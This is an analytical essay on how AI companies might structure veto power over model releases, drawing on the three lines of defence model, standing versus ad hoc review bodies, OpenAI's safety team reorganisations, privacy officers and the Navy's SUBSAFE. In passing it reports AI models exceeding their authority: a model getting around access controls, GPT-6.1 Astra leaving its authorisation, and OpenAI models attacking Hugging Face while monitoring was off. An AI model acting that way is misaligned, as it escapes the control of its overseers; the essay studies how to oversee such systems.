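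An organisation chart would not show either of those remaining routes, so an AI company that has moved its reviewers to a new reporting line should check who contributes to their performance ratings and who draws up its layoff lists. A project manager who gives annual feedback on a tester may keep much of the influence that the move was meant to remove.

The reform also covered only some of Boeing's dangers. A few weeks before the panel reported, the cover over an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The fault occurred in the factory, so engineers who reported to the chief engineer could have judged the design well without knowing about the missing bolts.

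### Who could say no under the three lines model

Many companies outside AI separate managing work from checking it by using the "three lines of defence" model, which divides responsibility for risk between managers, a risk function and internal auditors. Schuett proposes a version for AI companies.

| Line | Who would be in it | Main job | Who hears its reports | Veto over a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
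| First | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief scientist or technology chief | Build the model and manage its risks | Senior management and the board | No separate veto, but these managers make the operating decisions |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer | Support the managers, monitor them and challenge them | Chief executive and the board's risk committee | None |
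| Third | Internal audit | Check whether the first two lines work | The board's audit committee | None |

In Schuett's account, the board sits above all three lines of defence and comes closest to holding a veto, because it can replace the chief executive or block a major strategic decision. Internal audit gives the board information that doesn't depend on the executives.

The model keeps the risk function firmly in an advisory role, as Schuett's treatment of lawyers shows. A legal team belongs to the second line if it only supports managers and has no power to decide, but it can count as part of the first line if it is responsible for making the company comply. By the same test, a risk officer with a veto would no longer fit neatly in the second line, because the officer would share responsibility for the decision.

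A company could reasonably give the veto to a risk officer. An officer who has approved a model has a reason to defend it later, and so might be a worse critic of it, but internal audit would still check both the officer and the managers. Giving the veto to internal audit would be worse, since the auditors would then have to assess their own decisions and nobody else inside the company would be left to do it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' published policies gave internal auditors no role, so many AI companies may have to create this check before they can rely on it.

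There is little direct evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it does, despite its popularity. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. There is somewhat more evidence for internal audit by itself. In one survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The study was small and measured only perceptions, so it can't show that risk fell.

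Critics of the model point out that the second line often lacks the skill to challenge the first, and may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. Both problems could be serious at an AI company, where few people outside research understand the newest models. Schuett nevertheless advises companies in general not to give second-line duties to their technical safety teams, which rarely think of risk management as their job. A chief risk officer who followed that advice could report directly to the board and have a salary the research department didn't control, but might still need to borrow safety researchers to find out whether a model was dangerous.

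## Should the veto belong to a standing body or to a team formed for each decision?

A company could give the veto to a standing body, which has permanent staff and fixed powers, or to an ad hoc team, which works on a single decision and then breaks up. A chief risk officer's department is a standing body. If the officer borrows safety researchers to examine one model, that group is an ad hoc team. The company could have a permanent committee rule on every model, or it could pick a few people who understand the model in question and let them decide.

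### How the two compare

A team formed for each decision has the advantage in expertise. If a company's new model is unusually good at designing biological viruses and its next one at hacking into banks, the company can choose virologists to review the first and security researchers to review the second. A standing committee of five might have one of each, and the other members would mostly have to rely on the relevant expert's judgment.

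A standing committee remembers past decisions better than a new team does. If its members approved the last model on condition that the researchers repaired its logging, they can ask whether the repair was made. A new team would know about the condition only if somebody had written it down and passed it on. But people who have accepted the same fault several times may stop seeing it as a fault, as NASA's staff did with damaged seals. A newcomer is more likely to ask about it. OpenAI (2023) tried to get some of both advantages by giving its Safety Advisory Group one-year terms with some reappointments.

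A standing body is faster than an ad hoc team only if it meets often. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier report in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, had two official meetings a year. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, normally requires eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and two days' notice for remote ones. Still, a company forming an ad hoc team from scratch must find members, give them access to secret material and brief them before they can begin.

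Consistency depends heavily on who picks the members. Suppose ten people are qualified to review a borderline model, and four would block it while six would approve it. A standing committee of three that decides by majority will tend to treat similar models alike, though its decisions may be consistently wrong. If the company instead draws three names at random for each decision, 40 of the 120 possible teams would block the model, so the chance of a veto is one third. Two such models would get opposite decisions about 44% of the time.

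A manager who knows all ten reviewers in a pool and can freely choose three for each decision can get whichever answer they want. Giving each member a veto wouldn't prevent this, since the manager could choose three lenient reviewers. Whoever appoints a standing committee can also favour lenient people, but has to choose them before knowing which models they will judge.

### Does novel work need a fluid team to stop it?

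The best-known case for fluid teams comes from *The Management of Innovation* (1961), Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker's study of about 20 British firms, many of them in electronics. In the firms they called "mechanistic", managers divided the work into specialised jobs with precise duties, and instructions came down the hierarchy. In "organic" firms, people kept redefining their jobs as they worked, talked across departments and followed whoever knew most about the problem at hand. Burns and Stalker thought the mechanistic form suited stable conditions and the organic form suited changing ones, where problems arise that nobody could have assigned to a specialist beforehand.

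This describes much of the work of building an AI model. A researcher trying to improve a model's coding may discover that it has learned to get around its access controls. In a mechanistic firm, the researcher would report this upwards and wait for a manager to work out whose job it was. In an organic firm, the researcher would walk over to a security engineer, who might lead the work for the next week.

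The argument applies less well to stopping the work. An organic team makes progress because its members adjust to one another, but a veto is most useful when one person refuses to adjust. The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation against launching after NASA, their customer, objected. Loosely defined jobs also make it unclear who may halt a project, and the project can continue while people argue about who has that authority.

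Finding out whether a new model is dangerous is novel work, so Burns and Stalker's reasoning supports a fluid team for the investigation. The launch decision that follows is much less novel, because such decisions recur even though the danger differs each time. On Galbraith's ladder, recurring decisions call for a permanent team. Armed forces also use standing boards to review the safety of weapons.

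A standing body with a narrow remit could miss an unfamiliar danger. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its authorisation fell outside the three areas in which OpenAI sets danger levels, so a committee with a veto over only those areas might have had no authority to act on it. Burns and Stalker saw mechanistic firms respond to new problems by creating specialist posts, whose holders then depended on the problems continuing. A permanent veto office could develop a similar interest in finding faults. They studied how firms coped with new technology and markets, however, so their research gives no direct evidence about accidents.

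### The board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a standing body, the joint Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed the most advanced models before their first release or use in products. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement for the UK's AI safety summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review, and their teams prepared detailed files on each model's risks and tests. Microsoft dated the process to 2021, well before any law required one, and said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. After the board reviewed a model, Microsoft carried out a separate safety review of the product that contained it.

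The joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft had institutional memory, fixed triggers and members from two companies with somewhat different interests. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a *New Yorker* investigation found that in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. If the reporting is right, OpenAI's objection was not enough to stop Microsoft, which ran Bing and could start the test without anyone else's help.

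A second dispute became public in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, presumably the one shared with Microsoft. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu sobre padrões* (2026) adds that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's.

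Murati's testimony is one person's sworn account, and Musk owns a competing AI company. This dispute may not have led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. BNN Bloomberg (2024) quotes Bret Taylor, who later chaired the board, as saying that an independent review found the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety.

In both reported cases, people disagreed about whether the model had to go before the board. A board with better experts or clearer standards would have made no difference. Murati noticed the discrepancy because she asked the lawyer herself, and a safeguard shouldn't depend on an executive deciding to check.

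### Two outside boards that lost their members' trust

Google announced an external AI council in 2019, with eight members and plans for four meetings a year and a published report summarising the discussions. Employees petitioned for the removal of two controversial members. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced that he was resigning in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it.

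Schuett and colleagues conclude that choosing the first members badly can destroy a board, and suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should often make the choice. An ad hoc team would be easier to replace, but a company that formed a new one for each model would risk choosing badly each time.

Axon's AI ethics board lasted about three years, long enough to build some experience. In June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. The board's decisions did not bind Axon, so it had no veto over the plan.

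### One trial, with rules fixed beforehand

In medical research, a temporary team can have some of the consistency of a permanent one. The sponsor of a large clinical trial, usually a drug company, often appoints a data monitoring committee of doctors and at least one statistician who have no other part in the trial. The committee can compare the patients on the new drug with the others while the trial is running, which the sponsor normally can't do. It disbands when the trial ends.

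Before anyone sees the results, the sponsor and the committee agree on a charter that sets out how often the committee will meet and what evidence would lead it to recommend stopping. The charter matters because repeated looks at the data make it more likely that the committee will be misled by chance. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of suggesting that it does. Five evenly spaced looks at the accumulating data, each at that level, raise the chance to about 14%. Statisticians therefore set much stricter limits for the early looks, commonly requiring a result that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand trials. Committees may act on weaker evidence when the drug seems to be harming people.

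In December 2006, Pfizer ended a trial of its heart drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients on the advice of the trial's monitoring committee. By then, 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 of those not taking it. Formally, the committee could only advise, as is usually the case in drug trials. But a sponsor that continued a trial after such a warning would have to justify itself to regulators and to the ethics committees that protect patients.

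A reinforcement learning run resembles a clinical trial in some ways, because evidence accumulates during the work and someone must keep deciding whether to continue. Before a run, an AI company could set a limit on how often the model may probe its surroundings before training stops. Reviewers would then apply a limit the company chose before it knew how valuable the model would be.

The comparison with clinical trial committees fails when nobody knows what to count. A trial committee can count deaths and compare two groups of patients, but an AI company usually has no equivalent comparison group, and the worst behaviour may be something not listed in its charter. The company would still need someone with the power to stop a run for an unlisted reason.

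### Two published designs

Schuett and colleagues set out options for an ethics board but don't recommend one form for every company. Its committees could be permanent, such as one that reviews every release, or temporary, such as one that advises on a merger. The board could also give outside experts a vote on a single question without making them permanent members.

Schuett and colleagues distinguish between ethics boards inside and outside the company when they discuss whether a board's decisions should be binding. An external board can have a contract that makes its decisions legally binding, though a company willing to pay the penalty could still break it. The contract could also require the company's directors to match the ethics board's majority in order to override it. If eight of the board's ten members voted against a release, 80% of the directors would have to vote for it. Schuett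 and colleagues expect few companies to give up that much power. In 2023, the only board they knew of with binding decisions was Meta's, which had power over content but not over the release of AI models.

They consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, and senior managers can disband the board. But a veto can work inside a company without being enforceable in court. If the engineers who control a release refuse to proceed without the board's sign-off, the board can stop a launch for as long as managers leave that requirement in place.

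Stix and colleagues propose a more specific arrangement for models that a company uses internally. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test a new system, with outside experts where needed, and apply safeguards. The team would then report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which could demand more tests before making the final decision. If the board approved the system, it would write the rules on who could use it and for what. The team would give staff access only after that, and would keep checking that they followed the rules.

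The board would consist of independent experts appointed by the company, or of government officials if the system raised national security concerns. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders because they have fewer conflicts of interest than employees, but warn that an external board may fail if others can overrule or disband it. They cite OpenAI's previous board as an example.

Separating the testers from the people who decide creates a clear chain of responsibility, but the board would get most of its information from the company's own staff. Its workload would also be heavy, as Stix and colleagues suggest that it might review internal use every day. Schuett and colleagues, however, found no external ethics board that seemed to require full-time work. A part-time board with that workload could easily end up approving whatever the team recommended.

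### A permanent office that calls in specialists

A company could combine the two forms by giving the veto to a small permanent office and having it call in specialists for each case. A case might go like this:

1. **Opening:** a written list states which events need the office's sign-off, such as a large training run, first internal use or a public release. The office can open other cases itself.
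2. **Selection:** the office decides what expertise the case needs and draws names at random from a list of suitable people whom the board has already approved.
3. **Examination:** the specialists get the model and the full test results. Each writes an opinion before hearing the others, so that one confident person doesn't sway them all.
4. **Decision:** the office approves or blocks the model by a fixed date and records its reasons and any conditions.
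5. **Follow-up:** the specialists return to their jobs, and the office checks whether the research team has met the conditions.

The office supplies the memory and most of the consistency, and the specialists supply the expertise. The company would still have to decide whether to give the specialists votes. Specialists with votes could outvote an office that didn't understand the danger, but decisions would vary more from case to case. As a compromise, the office could make the final decision but be required to answer any specialist's written objection before approving a model.

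Events at OpenAI in September 2026 suggest how fast this office would need to work. Eight days after the research model's breach on the 20th, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. If recruiting and briefing a new team took ten working days, the team for the breach would still have been forming when the GPT-6.1 decision was due. The office might need only two days if it kept a list of people who already had access and training.

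Releases would be only part of the office's work. Suppose a company makes 4 public releases and 8 internal deployments a year and reviews 12 training runs. If forming a team took ten days, the 24 cases would take 240 working days in total, so on average about one team would be waiting to start at any time. If it took two days, the total would fall to 48. The office could reduce the total further by deciding routine cases alone. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait after training a frontier model would leave enough time for most such reviews.

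The staff on duty should be able to pause a model that is attacking something at once, without convening a panel. Specialists could then judge whether it was safe to restart. Their availability may be a bigger problem than the time they need, since the people who understand a breach best will be busy repairing it.

### Who may call the specialists, and who picks them?

The combined design is weakest when somebody decides that a case needs specialists and chooses them. In the earlier example with ten reviewers, a random panel of three had a one-third chance of blocking the borderline model. If the head of research filled one seat with a lenient reviewer and the other two were filled at random, the chance would fall to about 17%. If the office filled that seat with a strict reviewer instead, it would rise to about 58%.

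Random selection removes much of this influence, but it can't be completely random, because a draw from all ten might leave out the only virologist. Somebody has to decide what kind of danger the case involves, and a manager could keep the biologists off the panel by getting a model classified purely as a cybersecurity case. The office should therefore classify the case itself, and any employee should be able to tell it about any dangers it has missed.

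The right to convene matters at least as much. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board which can hold special meetings only at the company's request can't respond properly to an emergency. Axon announced its drone plan without first consulting its board, and Murati's testimony concerned a claim that a model was exempt from review. A company could make both problems less likely by requiring the office's sign-off for every release, including exempt ones. Someone could still bypass the office, but they would be breaking a rule. A lawyer who thought a model was exempt would have to tell the office in writing.

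The office and the head of research may still disagree about whether a training run or an internal test needs a case. A committee of the board could settle the disagreement while the work is paused. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, gives the board's safety committee the authority to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. However, the framework that followed in April mentions only the committee's power to review decisions and demand information.

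The board could approve the list of specialists once a year, before anyone knows which cases will come up. This works if the list is long enough. If only four people understand a particular danger and all four helped build the model, a random draw among them won't produce an independent review, and the office will have to find somebody outside the company.

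## When does a separate safety unit become cut off from the work?

An office with permanent staff and its own budget can still lose touch with the models it judges. It then becomes a stovepipe, meaning that information and authority move up and down its own hierarchy but hardly reach other units. Its members can say no without risking their pay, but they don't learn enough about the models, or learn it soon enough, to know when they should.

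### How separation turns into isolation

Suppose an AI company worries that its safety testers depend too much on the head of research, so it moves them into a separate department. Before the move, a researcher who noticed something odd could ask the tester at the next desk. Now the researcher has to send a request to another department, and is likely to wait until the model is finished and needs approval.

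*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They said product teams often came to the ethics staff after training a model and shortly before deploying it. A serious objection then meant rushing to change the model before the launch date, if that was still possible.

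A late review leaves testers only a few days, and they need computing power to use those days well. If the research department controls the machines, it will probably want to use them for the launch. At the companies covered by the interviews, product managers decided how much time and money went into each project. When nobody had set aside resources for ethics work, ethics staff sometimes tried to persuade the product team to pay for it, which meant asking a manager to fund work that might delay the manager's own launch.

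A unit that can't run its own experiments falls behind. Its testers read about new training methods instead of trying them, so their tests suit older models. The best engineers may leave for research, where the work is more interesting. The interviews contain less direct evidence of this, but they show how easily a team can lose knowledge. One doctoral student had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried.

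Colleagues then start to see the unit as an obstacle, and they have some reason to. An objection that might have required a few days of redesign at the planning stage may delay the launch if it comes after months of training. The interviewees said some product staff responded defensively to their concerns, while others acknowledged the concerns but said they would not act on them. Some ethics workers gave up on indifferent teams and spent their time with teams that wanted help. This was a sensible way to get something done, but it meant the least careful teams could get the least scrutiny.

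A safety unit that has been cut off sees only what other people choose to show it. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team. He said each product team had its own standards and ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

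A veto would interrupt this process only at the end. Researchers would have to consult the safety unit before a launch, but they would still have reasons to do so late and to share as little information as possible. The unit would then have formal authority but lack the information it needs to exercise real authority.

These interviews can't establish how common the problem is. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated. Much of their work concerned harms such as unfair treatment of some groups of users, and a chief executive might take a warning that a model can break into computer networks more seriously. But a launch deadline limits the time for a late review in the same way, whatever danger the reviewer is looking for.

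### When safety is everybody's job

One response is to have no separate unit and make every team responsible for the safety of its own work. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, show how this can go wrong. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people who worked on making AI fairer or more accountable at 19 organisations. More than half worked on this alone, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs.

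The interviewees often didn't know who was responsible for what, so some work was left undone. One said that new concerns prompted the question "Whose job is this?" Volunteers had trouble getting credit for the work in their performance reviews. Several interviewees thought their seniority was the only reason colleagues listened to their concerns. A data scientist who saw ethical problems struggled to communicate between managers and the responsible AI team, and found that people didn't welcome scrutiny.

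The researchers recruited interviewees partly through referrals, so the sample probably favours well-connected people. If even these people struggled to find out whose job it was, a junior employee would probably struggle more.

Spreading safety work across teams can also hide a danger that no single team can see. Suppose three teams each assess a different kind of risk from a new model. Each estimates a 5% chance of a severe accident and approves the model, because each team's limit is 6%. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe accident is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the company's limit for the whole model were 10%, the model would exceed it even though every team had followed its instructions.

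Risks may also combine. The cybersecurity team might find a model fairly good at breaking into systems but accept the risk because the model follows instructions. Another team might know that the model sometimes goes beyond its assigned task but consider this a nuisance, since it has only seen the model edit the wrong files. Neither team would be alarmed until somebody put the two findings together.

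Rakova and her co-authors presented their early findings at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed how to improve an invented AI company. Several groups wanted vetoes at many levels, from employees with whistleblower protection to internal committees, investors and directors, and they wanted a decision to stop work to be final. Vetoes at several levels would make the company less dependent on one office that might be cut off. But each extra veto blocks more safe models, and a mistaken veto can't be corrected if it is final. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and no company had tested their proposals.

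### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has closed or rearranged several specialised teams since 2024. The first was Superalignment, which researched how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Jan Leike, one of its founders, resigned in 2024 and complained publicly that safety culture had come second to shiny products, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. OpenAI later closed its AGI Readiness team and, in early 2026, its Mission Alignment unit.

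Leike's complaint fits the pattern of a separate safety unit losing out to product launches. But it is one departing employee's view, and Superalignment was a research team, so its closure is weaker evidence about units that review models for release.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a new vice president in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also reports that one executive would run both teams. Amelia Glaese, who helped explain the training pause in August, held such a post.

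An executive in charge of both safety and research can make sure that safety staff hear about experiments early and get computing time. But the same executive is responsible for research results, so this arrangement brings back the conflict of interest that a separate reporting line would remove.

A dispute followed over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as biological and cyber risk. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing and Altman had asked employees to cut back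 on "side quests".

Constantin (2026), relaying the Financial Times report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job but that "no single team now holds the whole picture." Dylan Scandinaro, who led the team after joining from Anthropic in February, moved to work on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Adnkronos.

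OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat, adding that the leaders for the three risk areas all reported to Jain, the head of safety. The company gave Constantin the same statement. In an update to her article, she acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publication. She also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed that risk areas had been assigned to senior staff in existing teams.

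The two accounts therefore agree on much of the structure but differ over whether these people still form a team. A team usually has regular meetings, shared staff and somebody who writes a single assessment of each model. Three specialists with the same boss may have none of these. Jain could still combine their findings, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers all three risk areas before it makes a recommendation. But a group that receives three finished reports may miss a danger that none of the specialists thought was theirs to describe. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by saying who writes the combined assessment and what staff that person has.

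If both accounts of the reporting lines are right, the specialists work in other teams but report to Jain, the head of safety. This could keep them close to the work without giving the managers they check control over their careers, provided Jain also decides their pay and promotion.

Reorganising again so soon has drawbacks, even if the new structure is good. ETV Bharat reports that some OpenAI employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. Ali and colleagues found in their interviews that ethics staff relied on working relationships because they had no formal power, and that frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships. A safety specialist who has just learned which researchers will speak frankly may have to start again.

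### How privacy officers stayed close to the work

Companies have faced a similar problem with privacy, which also needs attention at the top and in the details of each product. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders. Their wider research eventually included almost a hundred interviews with privacy officers, regulators and other specialists in five countries.

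The leading American companies combined a senior privacy officer, who could take part in strategy and speak to the board, with trained staff inside the business units. One officer had 20 people working only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their units. The unit staff reported to the privacy officer at some companies and to their unit managers at others. Bamberger and Mulligan told the legal scholar Solove that a company can't confine privacy to one person or compliance unit, because the important choices come up throughout the design of a product.

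Drawing on their research on American federal agencies, Mulligan and Bamberger conclude in *The Modern Privacy Function* that the daily work of privacy staff requires "trusted insider status, not independence." That work included impact assessments, which examine how a project will affect people's privacy. To do these well, privacy staff had to be in the room with the lawyers and technical staff when a project took shape. One interviewee said, "you can't get in the tent if you are totally independent". But the same office might also have to fight senior managers over the agency's priorities, and could then lose the trust it needed for its daily work.

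Someone with a veto needs independence, so an AI company would do better to split safety work into two jobs. Safety engineers inside the project teams could find problems and help fix them, while a person outside those teams decided whether to stop a model. The engineers could then remain useful colleagues even when the veto holder was unpopular.

The privacy research is encouraging but limited evidence. The researchers picked officers with strong reputations, who then described their own programmes. A company that copied this structure and failed would probably not have been in the sample. Privacy staff can also often solve a problem by changing a feature, whereas the safe choice with an AI model may be to abandon it. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that a law requiring companies to have a chief privacy officer would produce the same results, so an AI company should not expect much from creating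 the title alone.

### Keeping reviewers close without losing their independence

A company can place a safety engineer in each project team, where she works beside the researchers and attends their meetings, while the safety department decides her pay and promotion. Unlike in an ordinary matrix organisation, the project manager has no formal influence over her career.

Placing a tester from the central safety department in each project team takes a lot of staff. A company with ten testers and ten projects would have nobody left in the department to compare the projects. An embedded tester may also come to share her teammates' view of the risks, even if her salary is secure. And if she reports every fault, her teammates may stop confiding in her. The company could ease this last problem by sending test results and incident logs to the safety department automatically, so that she doesn't have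 to report on her teammates.

The support for placing staff this way comes from people's own accounts. The privacy officers thought it essential, and some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said responsible AI roles inside product groups helped their work. Neither study measured whether such staff prevented harm, or compared staff paid by the central department with staff paid by the project.

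Rotation is meant to move people before they become too attached to a project. Suppose a tester in the central safety department notices 40% of a project's serious problems and reports 95% of those, so the department hears about 38%. The table gives invented figures for a tester who joins the project team instead. As she learns the work, she notices more problems but also becomes more willing to excuse the ones she finds.

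| Year in the project team | Problems she notices | Share of those she reports | Problems the department hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Second | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| Third | 85% | 60% | 51% |
| Fourth | 85% | 40% | 34% |

By the fourth year, the department would learn less from her than from the tester it had kept at the centre. With these figures, moving testers every two years works best. The department would hear of 58% of problems on average, compared with 48% if it moved them every year and 50% if it moved them every four years. A real company would not know these rates in advance, but it could compare each tester's reports with the problems that came to light later.

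Rotation strengthens independence only if testers move between projects while staying in the safety department, so that they have no future research manager to please. None of these interview studies tested planned rotation, but their findings on reorganisations suggest that moving people too often would destroy the contacts that make them useful.

A guaranteed right to data and meetings does little to reduce the safety department's independence, because the department no longer has to rely on anyone's goodwill for access. The right would need to cover the models, the full test results and a fixed share of computing power, since reviewers who can't run their own tests still depend on other people's choice of questions. Researchers would have less computing time for their own work, and the risk of leaks would rise somewhat as more people gained access to an unreleased model.

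Researchers could get around a reviewer's right to attend meetings by settling the important questions beforehand, and they may not speak frankly when the reviewer is present. The right therefore works best alongside a safety engineer whom the team already trusts. The privacy officers' insistence on early access supports such a right, though this is again the opinion of experienced people. AI companies would struggle to argue that such access is impractical, since OpenAI has already agreed to give outside evaluators much of it.

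Starting the review at the beginning of a project addresses the problem of late consultation. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that consultation went well when a product was still an idea, because the team could easily change direction. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of product development and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. Most of those who described this process liked it, which suggests that they found it workable but doesn't show whether it made the products safer.

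Sorting cases this way also means that a small team doesn't have to audit every product, which the director who had never consulted the fairness team reasonably said it couldn't do. But a project team that fills in its own assessment can describe a risky project as routine. The safety department could discourage this by examining a random sample of the projects that teams rated low risk.

Early review also makes reviewers less independent. A reviewer who has helped design a model's safeguards will find it awkward to say at launch that the safeguards don't work. The company could have one reviewer advise the project and another sign off on the result. The second reviewer would start with less knowledge of the model and would need the first one's notes, including the advice the project team turned down.

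## How do armed forces separate safety authority from command, and would it work in a company?

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, lets any of three separate offices stop a submarine from going to sea, and keeps all three close to the shipyards' work. Other military arrangements leave the decision to commanders and mainly specify how senior they must be. An AI company could copy parts of both, although nobody in a company can give orders with the force of military law.

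### Why the Navy created SUBSAFE

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the Navy thinks a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. In the Navy's account, salt water short-circuited electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. Ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

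The Navy had received a warning. During Thresher's last stay in a shipyard, inspectors used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 joints of this kind and found 14% of them substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints on the submarine were faulty. But the inspectors were working on a "not-to-delay" basis, so they checked only what they could without holding up the ship, and Thresher went to sea. An AI company does something similar if it runs only the safety tests it can fit in before the launch date.

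SUBSAFE began less than two months after the accident. It is meant to keep water out of a submarine and to bring the submarine to the surface if water gets in. Separate programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that this narrow focus makes the extra rigour more acceptable and practical. An AI company would similarly find it easier to accept a veto limited to the risk of a model breaking out of its test environment than one covering everything that could go wrong.

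### Three offices that must agree

A programme manager runs the construction or overhaul of a submarine and is responsible for its cost and schedule. A technical authority, like the one NASA later created, sets the requirements and is the only one who can waive them. A third office, for safety and quality assurance, runs SUBSAFE and audits the organisations that work under it. That office's engineers can challenge both the technical authority and the programme manager.

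The manager can choose only from designs that the technical authority has accepted, which prevents many arguments. A manager who is behind schedule can pick the quickest of these designs, but can't use the delay to justify one that the authority hasn't accepted.

When the work is finished, the manager presents a file of evidence to a senior certifying official. Representatives of the other two offices attend, and both must concur. According to Sullivan, each participant can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The official must also confirm that everyone agrees and discuss any dissent. The Navy does this before sea trials and reviews the submarine again before it enters unrestricted service.

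Requiring three approvals would normally block many safe projects, as the earlier calculation showed. But these offices check different things. The manager vouches for the finished work, the technical authority judges it against the engineering requirements, and the safety office checks whether people followed the programme's rules. They should therefore be wrong about the same project less often than three reviewers who read the same test report.

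The offices are not fully independent. In Sullivan's account, the safety office and the technical authority's representative both belonged to the Undersea Warfare Directorate, whose head certified submarines after major overhauls. For those submarines, the two people who could object worked for the official who made the final decision, though Sullivan's own office, outside the directorate, had the final say on technical requirements.

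### What counts as evidence

The Navy certifies a submarine using "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact verifiable from observations, measurements or tests. The evidence must cover design, materials, fabrication and testing. For a weld, it includes a signed record of the work and the results of later tests. If the record is missing, the Navy has no basis for certification, however good the weld. Leveson adds that SUBSAFE doesn't use estimates of failure probability, because people usually can't verify them.

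An AI company could apply this rule to much of its safety work. For example, it could require a signed record that monitoring is on, and a log to prove it, before a training run. If OpenAI had applied such a rule to the model that attacked Hugging Face, somebody would have had to notice that its monitoring was off.

But a complete file can't prove that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. Engineers know roughly what pressure a pipe joint must withstand, but people testing a model may not know which behaviour to look for. Verifiable records are therefore good evidence that a company carried out its checks, but much weaker evidence that it chose the right ones.

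The Navy also requires submarines to stay certified through repairs. When workers disturb a critical system, the people who authorise, perform and certify the work must sign for it and show that they restored the system to its certified condition. AI models are much easier to change than submarines. An engineer can give an approved model internet access or another round of training in an afternoon. A company that copied the Navy's rule would have to reopen the approval after such a change, and decide in advance which changes are too small to require this.

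A typical SUBSAFE audit team has 20 to 30 members. About 80% come from other facilities in the programme and the rest from headquarters, so most auditors still do the kind of work they are checking and can use what they learn at their own facilities. Since 1986, audits have covered headquarters as well as individual submarines. Drawing auditors from other facilities can help keep safety units from becoming isolated, but a company with one research site would have few colleagues elsewhere to invite.

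The system also needs many qualified people, because an office can keep its formal veto after losing the staff who knew when to use it. Sullivan told Congress that his command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but had a net gain of only 300 after departures. He worried that further cuts would weaken its support and oversight of submarine work.

### How much credit does the structure deserve?

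Sullivan counts 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Leveson counts 15, or 16 including USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968. Both say the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, a record of nearly 50 years according to Leveson's book.

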